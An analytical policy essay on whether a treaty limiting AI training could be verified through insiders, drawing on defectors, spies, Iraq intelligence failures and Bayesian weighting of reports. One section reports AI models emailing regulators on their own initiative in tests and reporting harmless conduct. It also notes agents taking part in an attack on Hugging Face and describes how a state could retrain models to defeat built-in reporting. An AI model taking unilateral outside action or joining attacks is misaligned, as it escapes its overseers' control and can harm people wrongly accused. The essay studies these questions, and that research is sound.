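Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a business trip to Paris. He revealed that the Soviet biological weapons program was about ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. In January 1991, a British and American team secretly visited Biopreparat sites for the first time. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior deputy director of Biopreparat now known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, credits these two defections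 with revealing the program's full size.

Western governments learned of Soviet plans to make enormous quantities of plague, smallpox and anthrax during a war. Davis writes that at least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of biological agents, and that missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985. Soviet scientists had also genetically engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. Alibek's account helped convince Britain and the United States that the program was continuing after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and they were still confronting Russia about it in 1993.

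If all 65,000 employees had known the secret, Grimes's lowest *p* would give a 50% chance of exposure in less than three years and a 98% chance within 15. Someone actually revealed the program's size after about 15 years. Repeating Grimes's calculation with these figures gives a *p* of about 0.00007%, less than a fifth of his lowest estimate.

One explanation is that most of the staff knew too little to reveal much. Some of Biopreparat's sites were just workshops or garages. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about decisions at the top. But they picked up some information from military scientists, who let things slip while working with them or relaxing.

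Many insiders from Biopreparat, the civilian side of the Soviet biological weapons program, eventually spoke about it, but almost none from the military side did. After the Soviet Union dissolved, several Biopreparat scientists who had stayed in Russia wrote about their work or gave interviews. According to Zilinskas, none of the military officers and officials who ran the program has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Western experts never got into the Defense Ministry's sites, and Davis wrote in 1999 that the sites' capability remained largely unknown.

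Alibek's story also suggests that a treaty's inspections could weaken an insider's loyalty to a government that is cheating. Davis writes that the Soviet Union never believed the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. In his memoir, Alibek describes joining a Soviet delegation that inspected American sites in December 1991. He had expected to find a secret weapons program, and his failure to find one helped persuade him to quit. An engineer on B's secret training run may stay quiet because she assumes A is cheating too. If B's own inspectors visit A and find nothing, she may lose her best reason for staying silent.

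### The secret that reached Moscow

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. Because turnover was high, several hundred thousand worked on it at some point. Most did not know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for instance, operators adjusted dials to keep needles in the right range without knowing that the machines were separating uranium.

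The public learned about the bomb only when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima in August 1945. Earlier leaks had not revealed it. In March 1944, the *Cleveland Press* published an article about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico where J. Robert Oppenheimer led secret work. But the writer could only guess what the work was, and government censors tried to stop the story from spreading.

The Soviet government knew far more. At least four people at the Los Alamos laboratory gave it secrets: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Joseph Stalin had been receiving reports on the Manhattan Project for years when Harry Truman got his first full briefing, after becoming president in April 1945.

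This is better for a verifier than for the public, because A needs only one insider to tell it. If Los Alamos had between 2,000 and 4,000 staff over about two years, four spies imply a *p* of roughly 0.05% to 0.1% a year, at least twice Grimes's highest estimate. This figure is very rough, and it is biased upward because we chose a project that we know had spies.

The spies were also willing to help Moscow in particular. Fuchs was a communist, and Hall, who was 19 when he first contacted the Soviets, feared what an American monopoly on the bomb would lead to. An engineer in B may have no such sympathy for A, which is one reason to let her report to an international body.

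Strong moral objections don't necessarily make people talk. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944 because he thought Germany's failure to build a bomb removed the reason for building an American one. At the request of the security staff, he told colleagues he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He didn't publish a full account of his reasons until 1985.

### Why people don't decide independently

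The simple model assumes that each person decides independently whether to speak. In practice, the same circumstances influence everyone on a project, and B controls many of those circumstances.

Compartmentalization reduces *n*. If *p* is 0.5% and 300 people work on the secret run but only 20 understand that it breaks the agreement, the yearly chance of a report falls from 78% to about 10%. The other 280 could still give A useful facts in an interview, but they have no reason to volunteer anything.

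People on the same project also tend to share a mood. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole team is loyal and nobody will report, and a 50% chance that the team is unhappy and each person has a *p* of 1%. The average *p* is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one report among 300 people is now 48%. Adding more people barely helps, because the chance cannot go above 50%.

The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy *defectible* if its members have little to lose and much to gain by revealing it. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, points out that defectibility can change over time. Insiders may speak more readily after a change of government, for example, or may stay silent despite one because their fellow conspirators employ violent enforcers.

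Soviet insiders twice started talking after the state lost its power over them. The first time was during the Second World War, when Germany captured hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers, some of whom had worked at military sites before the war. Zilinskas reports that German officers learned a great deal from them about an earlier Soviet biological weapons program, though some of the information was wrong. The second time was after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

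A verifier of an AI agreement can't wait for B's government to collapse. It can try to raise the odds that an insider speaks in smaller ways, such as offering protection, making visits routine and telling staff what they are allowed to report. B will try to lower those odds. If it fears a leak, it can move doubters to other projects and keep the staff who depend on it most.

### Why two major proposals disagree

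Baker and colleagues say that a full version of any of their six verification layers could verify compliance on its own, though they are unsure how well the three that rely on people would work. Harack and colleagues expect more from hardware, and think whistleblower programs suit open settings but not militaries or secret government projects. The two groups overlap, since Miles Brundage co-authored both reports.

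Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what B would do. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale projects, which they expect to involve a large workforce. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a worst case, in which intelligence agencies and militaries use AI for sensitive work that a treaty may have to cover. They also assume that algorithms improve quickly and that B can spread training across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. B could then break the rules with fewer chips at each site, and perhaps with fewer people.

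They also differ on whether compulsory visits to a secure building would be enough to protect sources from B's surveillance and threats.

The Soviet program fits Harack and colleagues' view better, because its military side stayed silent even after the state collapsed. But Biopreparat's staff lived in a closed country and couldn't move to a rival employer. Many AI researchers today work for private companies, change jobs often and have friends at competing firms. Baker and colleagues' optimism therefore seems reasonable for a violation inside such a company.

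B decides where to cheat, so if A has good sources in B's companies, B will move the forbidden work to a military site with a small, loyal team. B would then have to do without most of its best researchers or explain where they had gone. A whistleblower program may therefore be useful even if nobody ever reports anything, because it makes cheating slower and harder for B.

The three human layers also rely on many of the same people. Suppose each has a 30% chance of catching a violation. If they were independent, at least one would succeed about 66% of the time. But if a loyal team that won't volunteer information also lies well in interviews and turns away foreign spies, the chance is closer to 30%. Intercepted communications don't depend on loyalty in the same way, so intelligence probably adds more to a whistleblower program than interviews do.

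### What open letters say about motive

Many AI staff have publicly expressed concern in two open letters, "A Right to Warn" in 2024 and "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026. Such letters suggest that some insiders put safety ahead of their employer's interests, as a whistleblower would have to.

But a signature is weak evidence that someone would report a secret. The people who signed "A Right to Warn" didn't reveal a hidden project or contact a foreign government. Even so, all four of the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, and they made up less than 0.4% of the company's staff, which numbered more than 1,000 at the time.

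*p* could be higher than that percentage. Some employees may not have heard about the letter, and others may have shared its concerns but doubted it would achieve anything. Someone who wouldn't sign a letter about general risks might still report a specific violation that frightened her. A treaty would also give her a clear rule that her employer had broken, which the signatories didn't have.

Public letters may also help B, because a government setting up a secret project can read the signatures and leave those people out. The staff who remain will be less likely to speak than the average AI researcher, so A will overestimate the chance that one of them speaks if it relies on surveys and letters from the wider industry.

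### Fewer people in the room

AI systems are taking over some of the work that now makes people potential witnesses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to rate the work.

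They don't mean that Anthropic has 26% fewer potential witnesses, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and someone who no longer writes code may still know exactly what it is for. But if automation eventually let B do with 30 people what now takes 300, the annual chance of a report would fall from 78% to 14%, with *p* still at 0.5%. B could also hire more selectively, which would reduce *p*.

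An engineer who supervises 20 AI agents may see much more of the project than one who spends months on a single component. This would make compartmentalization harder and partly make up for the smaller number of engineers. B also still needs people to build the data center, connect the power and replace broken chips. Automation of research will probably make these workers relatively more important as sources, even though they know less about what the chips compute.

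### Could the AI systems report violations?

Baker and colleagues suggest that if AI systems do the work, they could also be witnesses. A system that writes the training code and assigns jobs to chips might have more information about a secret run than any one employee, and it has no family for B to threaten.

In tests, some AI models have tried to report wrongdoing. In May 2025, Anthropic described experiments in which it gave Claude Opus 4 access to email and other tools and told it to act boldly in line with its values. In one, the model came across evidence that a fictional drug company was falsifying clinical trial safety data, and it emailed US regulators.

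Kushal Agrawal and colleagues studied this more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) by giving models ordinary office tasks in which the files contained signs of serious misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. They rose considerably when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex or the model had a detailed workflow to follow. This is discouraging for a verifier, because B's agents would be doing complex work under B's instructions.

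Models can also report conduct that isn't wrong. When Anthropic tested several models with its auditing tool Petri in October 2025, some tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy.

Anthropic has since discouraged Claude from going to outsiders on its own initiative. The constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave, basically rules out unauthorized whistleblowing for now. Anthropic's reasons include the harm that mistakes could do and doubts about Claude's judgment. A treaty could change this by authorizing AI systems to report to a named verifier, so they wouldn't have to decide for themselves whom to contact.

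B can test and retrain an AI witness before using it on the secret project, which it can't do with an engineer. Suppose a model reports a violation in one run out of 1,000. If B used 10,000 copies of it on the project, at least one would almost certainly report. But B could discover this beforehand by putting the model through thousands of fake violations, and then retrain it until the reports stopped. Successful retraining would affect every copy, so having more copies would no longer help A.

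B could also disconnect the project from outside networks, so that a report could not reach anyone outside. Or the AI systems might take part in the project, as many of OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

A treaty could require developers to build models that report violations, and let a verifier test them. A would give a declared model a staged violation and see whether it sent a report. This would test only the declared model, and B could use a version without the reporting behavior for its secret run. B might need only a few people to remove that behavior, and A would again be relying on one of them to speak.

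## False, mistaken and planted reports

If an engineer does speak, A still has to decide whether to believe her. Suppose she reports that B is secretly training a model on 10,000 chips, and suppose she is wrong. This could have happened in four ways:

- She misunderstood something that she really saw.
- She made the story up, perhaps for money, asylum or revenge on her employer.
- A rival of B planted the story, either by sending her or by feeding her false information.
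- A's own staff expected to hear about a secret training run, and took a vague remark to mean one.

Each kind of error needs its own remedy. For example, the threat of a fine may put off a liar, but it won't stop someone who is mistaken and sure she is right.

### Mistaking permitted work for a secret run

Suppose the agreement limits training but not *inference*, which means using a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions. B has a finished model write millions of practice problems for schools. Nobody is waiting for the output, so the chips can run at full speed day and night for weeks. The job has a code name, and managers have told staff not to discuss it in case competitors find out. A technician who maintains the hall could honestly conclude that he had found a secret training run.

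A might clear this up by asking the technician how large the saved files were, since checkpoints are much larger than practice problems, which are ordinary text. It could also ask what happened when equipment failed, as in the interview about the broken switch. The technician may have noticed both without knowing what they meant.

Some jobs are harder to classify as training or inference. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems and the developer uses the results to adjust it. The attempts are inference and may take up most of the computing time, but the job as a whole is training. Two honest engineers could describe such a job differently, so the agreement has to specify how to count it.

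An engineer can also get the amount of computation wrong. Nvidia advertises a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second for its H100 chip. If she multiplies this by 10,000 chips and 20 days, she gets about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, well over the agreement's limit of 10^25. But chips rarely reach their peak speed. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the figure used earlier for B's secret run, the total is about 6.9 × 10^24, which is under the limit. A should therefore ask her for the number of chips and the dates, and calculate the total itself.

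### Hussein Kamel's two messages

American leaders used two Iraqi sources to make the case for war in 2003. One had told the truth about the most important question, and the other had invented his story.

Hussein Kamel had run Iraq's weapons programs before he defected to Jordan in August 1995. Two weeks later, Rolf Ekéus, the head of the UN inspectors, and two colleagues questioned him in Amman for about three hours. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, the inspectors' record of the meeting, Kamel said that he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's chemical weapons and that nothing remained of the biological ones. He also said that Iraq had kept blueprints and molds for making missiles, and that an elite unit was hiding two launchers.

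The inspectors had reasons to be careful about Kamel's account. He first said Iraq had destroyed the biological weapons after inspections began, then said it had destroyed them before. One inspector told him they had found no traces of the destruction. The conversation also went through an interpreter, and some technical details were confusing. When an IAEA official suggested that Iraq's centrifuges used 20 megawatts of electricity, Kamel insisted on 20 kilowatts, a thousand times less.

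On the other hand, Kamel wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein, and could probably have won more foreign support by claiming that the weapons still existed. The inspectors could also check what he said against Iraqi papers. Two days before the interview, Iraqi officials had shown them more than 100 trunks and boxes at a farm that supposedly belonged to Kamel's family. The IAEA reported that the papers inside covered all categories of weapons. Kamel scoffed at the idea that he had hidden them there. The papers were useful whoever had hidden them, although Iraq could have removed some before handing them over.

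President Bush cited the defection in a televised speech on October 7, 2002, which Democracy Now! recounts. He said it had forced Iraq to admit producing anthrax, and he warned of a massive stockpile that nobody had accounted for, but he didn't mention Kamel's 1995 statement that the weapons were gone. *Newsweek* revealed the statement shortly before the invasion, according to FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*. By then nobody could question Kamel again, because gunmen had killed him soon after he returned to Iraq in 1996.

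The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, largely confirmed his account. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had apparently destroyed its biological weapons around the same time.

### Curveball's mobile laboratories

In early 2000, Washington began receiving reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany. American intelligence gave him the code name Curveball. He described trucks equipped to produce biological weapons, and claimed he was present when an accident killed 12 workers in 1998. By September 2001, a US military intelligence office had passed on almost 100 of his reports.

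In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied mainly on Curveball for the claim about mobile laboratories. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, repeated the claim to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003.

The laboratories didn't exist. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the official US inquiry into the mistake, describes several checks that exposed Curveball or could have done so:

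| Check | What it showed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Question him directly | He couldn't explain contradictions in his story | German intelligence refused access; CIA interviewers got it only in March 2004 |
| Compare his story with satellite images | A six-foot wall blocked the route he described for the trucks | Two foreign services noticed in 2001; US analysts guessed that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool them |
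| Ask former bosses and colleagues about him | He lost his job in 1995; the supposed designers of the laboratories didn't know him | US investigators asked after the invasion |
| Check his travel | He wasn't in Iraq at the time of the supposed accident | The CIA had the records by January 2004 |
| Check the three sources who seemed to support him | One was a known fabricator; another later took back his story | The fabricator's report stayed in use |

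US investigators could hardly have visited his old workplace while Saddam was in power, but they could have given more weight to the wall and pressed Germany harder for an interview with him.

Analysts confirmed that certain buildings stood where Curveball said they did, and American contractors found that his design would work. But a liar can describe a real building or read about fermentation equipment in a library. In December 2002, a CIA manager argued that such details didn't show he knew anything about biological weapons. She also noted that he had been more helpful when he needed the right to stay in Germany than after he received it, but an analyst who believed him won the argument.

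Nobody took full responsibility for deciding whether to trust him. The office that passed on his reports saw itself as a "conduit" and left the decision to the analysts, who had never met him. The October estimate called him "credible", apparently meaning only that his story was technically plausible, but most readers would have thought it meant he was trustworthy.

The CIA later suspected that Curveball had lied to get permanent asylum. He told the *Guardian* in 2011 that he had wanted to help overthrow Saddam, and he may have had both motives.

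The people who heard Curveball's story may have exaggerated it. Five German intelligence officials insisted that he had never claimed to produce germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*. Their account is hard to reconcile with the accident he supposedly witnessed, and they had their own reputations to protect. The original transcripts might settle the question, but German intelligence withheld them from the CIA, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

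### Planted stories

The CIA found no evidence that anyone had told Curveball what to say. But it concluded that the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam, was directing another defector, who described a possible new nuclear facility. His story also got into the October estimate, though the WMD Commission says it had a negligible effect on the overall conclusions.

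Documents can be fakes too. During the interview in Amman, the IAEA official showed Kamel a page that had arrived by fax that April and looked like a letter to him from an Iraqi official. Kamel called it false and said even the first phrase was wrong. The IAEA had also decided it was a fake. Kamel guessed that a foreign intelligence service, possibly Egypt's, had made it. A could likewise show a suspicious memo to someone who had left B's company and knew what its real memos looked like.

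In an AI agreement, a third country might plant a story to turn A and B against each other, or a company might plant one so that inspectors disrupt a competitor. B could also plant a false report about itself by sending a loyal employee to A. If A then demanded an inspection and found nothing, it would be less willing to act on a true report later. A can reduce this risk by quietly checking the story against the records it already has before it accuses anyone.

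### How much should one report count?

Suppose A believes, before hearing from anyone, that there is a 5% chance B is cheating. If B is cheating, A has a 40% chance of receiving a report this year. If B is innocent, there is still a 4% chance of a false report in the same year. These figures are illustrative.

In 1,000 cases like this, B would be cheating in 50, and 20 of those would lead to a report. B would be innocent in the other 950, and 38 of those would lead to a report. Of the 58 reports, 20 would be true, or about 34%. A single report is therefore more likely to be false than true, even though a guilty B is ten times as likely to prompt one as an innocent B.

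This factor of ten is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a violation than if there is none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, says that

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. One report changes the odds to 10 to 19, and a second, independent report changes them to 100 to 19.

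| What A hears | Likelihood ratio | Chance that B is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet, at the start of the year | – | 5% |
| One report | 10 | 34% |
| Two independent reports | 10 × 10 | 84% |
| One report and a copy of it | 10 × 1 | 34% |
| No report all year | 0.6 / 0.96 = 0.625 | 3% |

A copied report adds no evidence because it would exist whether or not the first report was true. In practice, two sources may be partly independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second engineer repeats what the first one told her and a 50% chance that she reaches her own conclusion. If both report a violation, the chance that B is cheating is about 41%, much closer to the 34% for a single report than to the 84% for two independent reports.

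A verifier that ignores this can become far too confident. If A treated just three reports from one person as independent, its confidence would rise from 5% to 98%. The WMD Commission warned of a similar danger in the US president's daily intelligence briefings, where a steady stream of reports could look like confirmation even when they all had the same source.

Preventing false reports can help more than attracting additional true ones. If every violation led to a report, but innocent states still faced a 4% risk of a false one, a single report would raise the estimated chance that a state is cheating to only 57%. If A instead left the chance that a violation leads to a report at 40% and cut the risk of a false report to 1%, the estimate would rise to 68%.

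Silence is weak evidence of innocence because 60% of violations would produce no report. It is even weaker if B has chosen a loyal team. If a violation had only a 10% chance of leading to a report, a silent year would lower A's estimate of the probability that B is in violation from 5% to about 4.7%. Further silent years add less evidence, because a team that kept quiet in the first year will probably keep quiet in the fifth. Five silent years would lower the original 5% to about 0.5% only if each year gave a fresh 40% chance of a report.

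A also has to let evidence count against its suspicions. US analysts reasonably thought at first that Iraq was probably hiding weapons, but they came to treat contrary evidence as proof that it hid them well. The CIA wrote in one memo that years of fruitless searches for the mobile laboratories "indicate they are well hidden". Because finding a laboratory would have made the analysts more confident that the laboratories existed, failing to find any should have made them at least slightly less confident.

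### Grading the source and the story

NATO and many intelligence services grade reports using a system that British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. A letter rates the source's reliability, based mainly on past reports, and a number rates how likely the new information is to be true. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. Analysts are supposed to choose the letter and the number separately, because a reliable source can repeat a false rumor and a habitual liar can tell the truth.

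In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course what these grades meant to them. The table gives the average chance they assigned that a report was true if they knew only its letter or only its number.

| Source | Average | Information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
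| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |

F and 6 mean that the analyst can't judge.

The captains varied widely around these averages. Depending on the captain, "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" each meant anything from a 40% to an 80% chance. Only about a quarter of the captains treated the letter and the number as independent. In an earlier Army field exercise, which Samet also describes, the two matched in 87% of the ratings (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% of all ratings were B2. If most reports get the same grade, the grade does little to help readers tell them apart.

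The captains mostly agreed on which combinations of grades were better than others, so the system had some use, but Samet thought a single estimate of how likely the report was to be true would work better. The study was small, and the officers in it were fairly junior.

A single estimate is easier to use in a calculation, but it doesn't show why the verifier has doubts. Suppose A gives a report a 40% chance of being true. If A doubts the source, it should look for someone else who knows about the run. If A doubts the story, it might check whether the building has enough power for 10,000 chips. It would be sensible to record both the estimate and the reason for it.

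Most AI whistleblowers will also be reporting for the first time, so A will have no past reports to judge them by. A could instead assess their access to the information, by asking what each one saw firsthand, what they heard from others, and whether their job would have let them see what they claim to have seen.

A source's record of accurate reports can also be part of a deception. During the Second World War, Britain took control of German spies in the country and had them send plenty of true information so that Germany would trust their false reports about where the Allies would land in France. B could do the same by letting a loyal employee report several small, real violations before a big false one.

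### Discouraging lies without silencing honest people

Paying only for confirmed reports, as Baker and colleagues propose, makes lying less attractive. Suppose the reward is $1 million, and A confirms half of the true reports but mistakenly confirms 1% of the false ones. An honest engineer would receive $500,000 on average and a liar $10,000. But if A accepts a matching story from the liar's friend as confirmation, a liar might succeed 20% of the time and receive $200,000 on average. Curveball might well have been paid under that standard, since other sources seemed to support him.

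Asylum is harder to handle this way. If A grants it only after confirming a report, an honest engineer may have to wait in danger while A investigates. If A grants it to anyone with a dramatic story, it will attract people like Curveball. A could base the decision on the danger an applicant faces and tell her that the importance of her information makes no difference, which would give her less reason to exaggerate. But an engineer who reports a serious violation will usually be in more danger than one who reports a minor one, so some incentive to exaggerate would remain.

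A also needs a way to withdraw a report that proves false. In May 2002, the US military intelligence office that handled Curveball's reports warned that one of the sources who supposedly backed up his account was a fabricator. But it didn't recall that source's report or attach the warning to it. Analysts started using the report again that July, and it ended up in both the October estimate and Powell's speech. An official who knew about the warning attended the meetings to prepare the speech but didn't realize that the information came from the same source. A could avoid this by listing every conclusion that depends on each source.

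People who have relied on a false report may not want to withdraw it. By the end of October 2003, CIA analysts investigating in Iraq had concluded that Curveball's story was "all false", but the agency didn't formally recall his reports until May 2004. The journalist Bob Drogin writes that the CIA blocked an officer, Jerry Watson, when he tried to get it to admit the truth, and that this ruined Watson's career. A verifier could give the power to withdraw reports to someone who had no part in accepting them.

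Some whistleblower laws already penalize deliberate lies. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to punish people who knowingly make false reports, but protects those who had reasonable grounds to believe what they said. In the United States, anyone who wants an SEC reward must declare, under penalty of perjury, that the information is true as far as they know.

Even a narrow penalty could frighten honest people. Suppose it halves the risk of a false report in the earlier example, from 4% to 2%. If the chance of a true report falls only slightly, from 40% to 35%, each report becomes more convincing, and one raises the chance of cheating to 48%. But if fear among honest engineers cuts the chance of a true report to 10%, one report raises the chance of cheating to only 21%, and A would hear about just one violation in ten.

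The verifier should decide whether a report was a lie, because B's courts would have an obvious reason to call a true report false. Calling a report a lie should also require proof that the engineer knew her story was untrue. An inspection that finds nothing isn't enough, because B may have moved the chips.

The Iraqi cases are a good reason to set a high standard of proof for punishing false reports. If inspectors had punished people whose stories seemed false at the time, Kamel would have been in more danger than Curveball. Kamel gave conflicting dates, and the inspectors had found no trace of the destruction he described, while US intelligence agencies were calling Curveball credible.

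## Spying and the loss of secrets through inspections and interviews

Because of the transparency-security trade-off, B has a reason to limit inspections and interviews even if it isn't cheating.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites, where they might also have spied. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only ones that needed inspections.

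### Enough access, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a mathematical model to explain why arms control negotiations fail. An agreement that lets state A monitor state B has to meet two conditions. A must be likely enough to catch B cheating that B would rather comply. The secrets A learns through monitoring must also not be so useful that A would rather exploit them, by attacking B or building up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

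Suppose B would gain 10 points from an undetected secret run and lose 30 if A caught it. B is then better off complying if its chance of getting caught is above 25%. Suppose also that A would keep the agreement unless B's secrets were worth more than 20 points to it. With these invented numbers, A and B have three options:

| A's access | Chance of catching B | Value to A of B's secrets | Result |
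|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 10% | 0 | B cheats |
| Inspectors count chips | 40% | 5 | Both sides comply |
| Inspectors read code and messages | 80% | 50 | A exploits what it learns |

If counting chips gave A only a 20% chance of catching the run, no option would work, and A and B would have no agreement even though both would be better off with one.

The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except whether B was cheating, A and B could always agree on some level of inspection, however tempted B was to cheat. The basic model assumes that A never mistakes an innocent B for a cheat. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest risk of false alarms wouldn't change the results much, but a higher risk would make agreements harder to sustain. This matters for reports from insiders, since false ones could outnumber true ones.

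The historical cases fit the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could easily follow their construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, but Britain refused to admit them, partly because it didn't want France to see how few weapons Britain had.

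In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify limits on medium-range missiles, then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The United States and the Soviet Union reached the INF Treaty after narrowing the inspections, for example by choosing a sensor for the Soviet missile factory that wouldn't reveal the design of permitted missiles.

### Can inspectors look at AI without seeing everything else?

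In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They compared them by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and businesses use each technology. Wide use matters because inspecting a technology with many uses can expose many unrelated secrets.

Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. But nuclear plants are usually separate from other military and industrial activity, so inspectors who visit them learn little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but the only secrets they mentioned were nuclear.

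Space technology has had both problems since the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses rely on satellites. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times to limit anti-satellite weapons.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and think attempts to limit it will fail. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead, because other states can see the effects. But nobody could respond until the damage was done.

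This seems too pessimistic about limits on large training runs. Vaynman and Volpe are thinking mainly of military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in their code. AI also isn't one of their 24 technologies, because they left out those that only support other weapons. A hall of 10,000 chips is much easier to recognize than a military program running on a laptop, though the same hall may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

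Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on making nuclear bomb fuel is easier to verify than a ban on turning the fuel into bombs, which could happen at many military bases. An AI agreement could similarly limit training in large data centers without limiting how armed forces use the finished models. A would need less access, but it would have to accept not knowing how B's army used the models.

### What a visitor could take home

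The risk to B depends on where A's staff go and whom they meet.

| Source | What A could learn | How it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | Number of chips, layout, cooling, power lines, weak points | In an inspector's memory or a sketch |
| Research office | Plans, test results, code on a screen | In memory, or with a hidden camera |
| Conversation with an engineer | Training methods, failed experiments, plans | In memory |
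| Model storage | The model's parameters, also called *weights* | On a device or over a network |

A model with 3 × 10^11 parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 600 gigabytes. A person would need more than 3,000 years to recite the parameters at three a second. But the weights would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and copying them at 100 megabytes a second would take 100 minutes. B can protect the weights by searching visitors and never leaving them alone with a computer.

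Searching visitors doesn't protect training methods. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind reported that developers were training overly large models on too little text. Their 70-billion-parameter model outperformed one four times its size that had used about as much computation. DeepMind published the finding, but if it had been a secret, an engineer could have given it away in one sentence by saying that developers should use about 20 tokens of text for each parameter.

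A should therefore start with people who assign jobs to chips or repair the equipment. They are likely to notice a secret run, but they probably know less than researchers about how to train a better model.

Records can also reveal more than A and B intended. War on the Rocks notes that a series of reports on chip use could show how often a company runs experiments, and that records of breakdowns could show how reliable its computers are. A could combine these records with job advertisements, publications and satellite images. It could also store the data and analyze them years later with better AI.

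### American spying through the UN inspectors

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which sent inspectors to Iraq in the 1990s, depended on governments for experts, equipment and intelligence. This gave the United States a chance to use the inspections for its own purposes.

In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at distant Iraqi sites to its headquarters in Baghdad. They also hid antennas in it, which picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders, according to a *Washington Post* investigation described in the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Gellman (1999), who wrote the investigation, reported that this kind of spying went on for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge and that UNSCOM gained nothing from it.

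The United States had already admitted to a separate operation, which it said it ran with UNSCOM to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. The aim was reasonable, but the security services that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that American officials said intelligence from the inspectors was a byproduct of their mission and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam Hussein. But the Arms Control Association cites press reports that the information helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

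Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, claimed that an inspection team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organized it. CBS News reported that he didn't provide proof of all his claims.

UNSCOM left Iraq just before the December 1998 strikes and never returned. Iraq had already stopped cooperating, so the spying scandal didn't end the inspections, but it made them harder to restart. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, which Hans Blix later led. Its staff worked for the UN, whereas governments had lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors.

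The CIA admitted in a report quoted in Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) that it was difficult to assess Iraq's weapons programs without access on the ground. Most of Curveball's false reports reached Washington before inspectors returned in 2002 and could check them.

### Why Saddam Hussein blocked inspectors

Gregory Koblentz, an American expert on biological weapons, argued in 2018 that Saddam blocked inspectors mainly because he feared a coup or assassination. Many people had assumed that he still had forbidden weapons. After the invasion turned up no stockpiles, the usual explanation was that he had wanted Iran to believe he had them. Coe and Vaynman base their account of Iraq on Koblentz's research.

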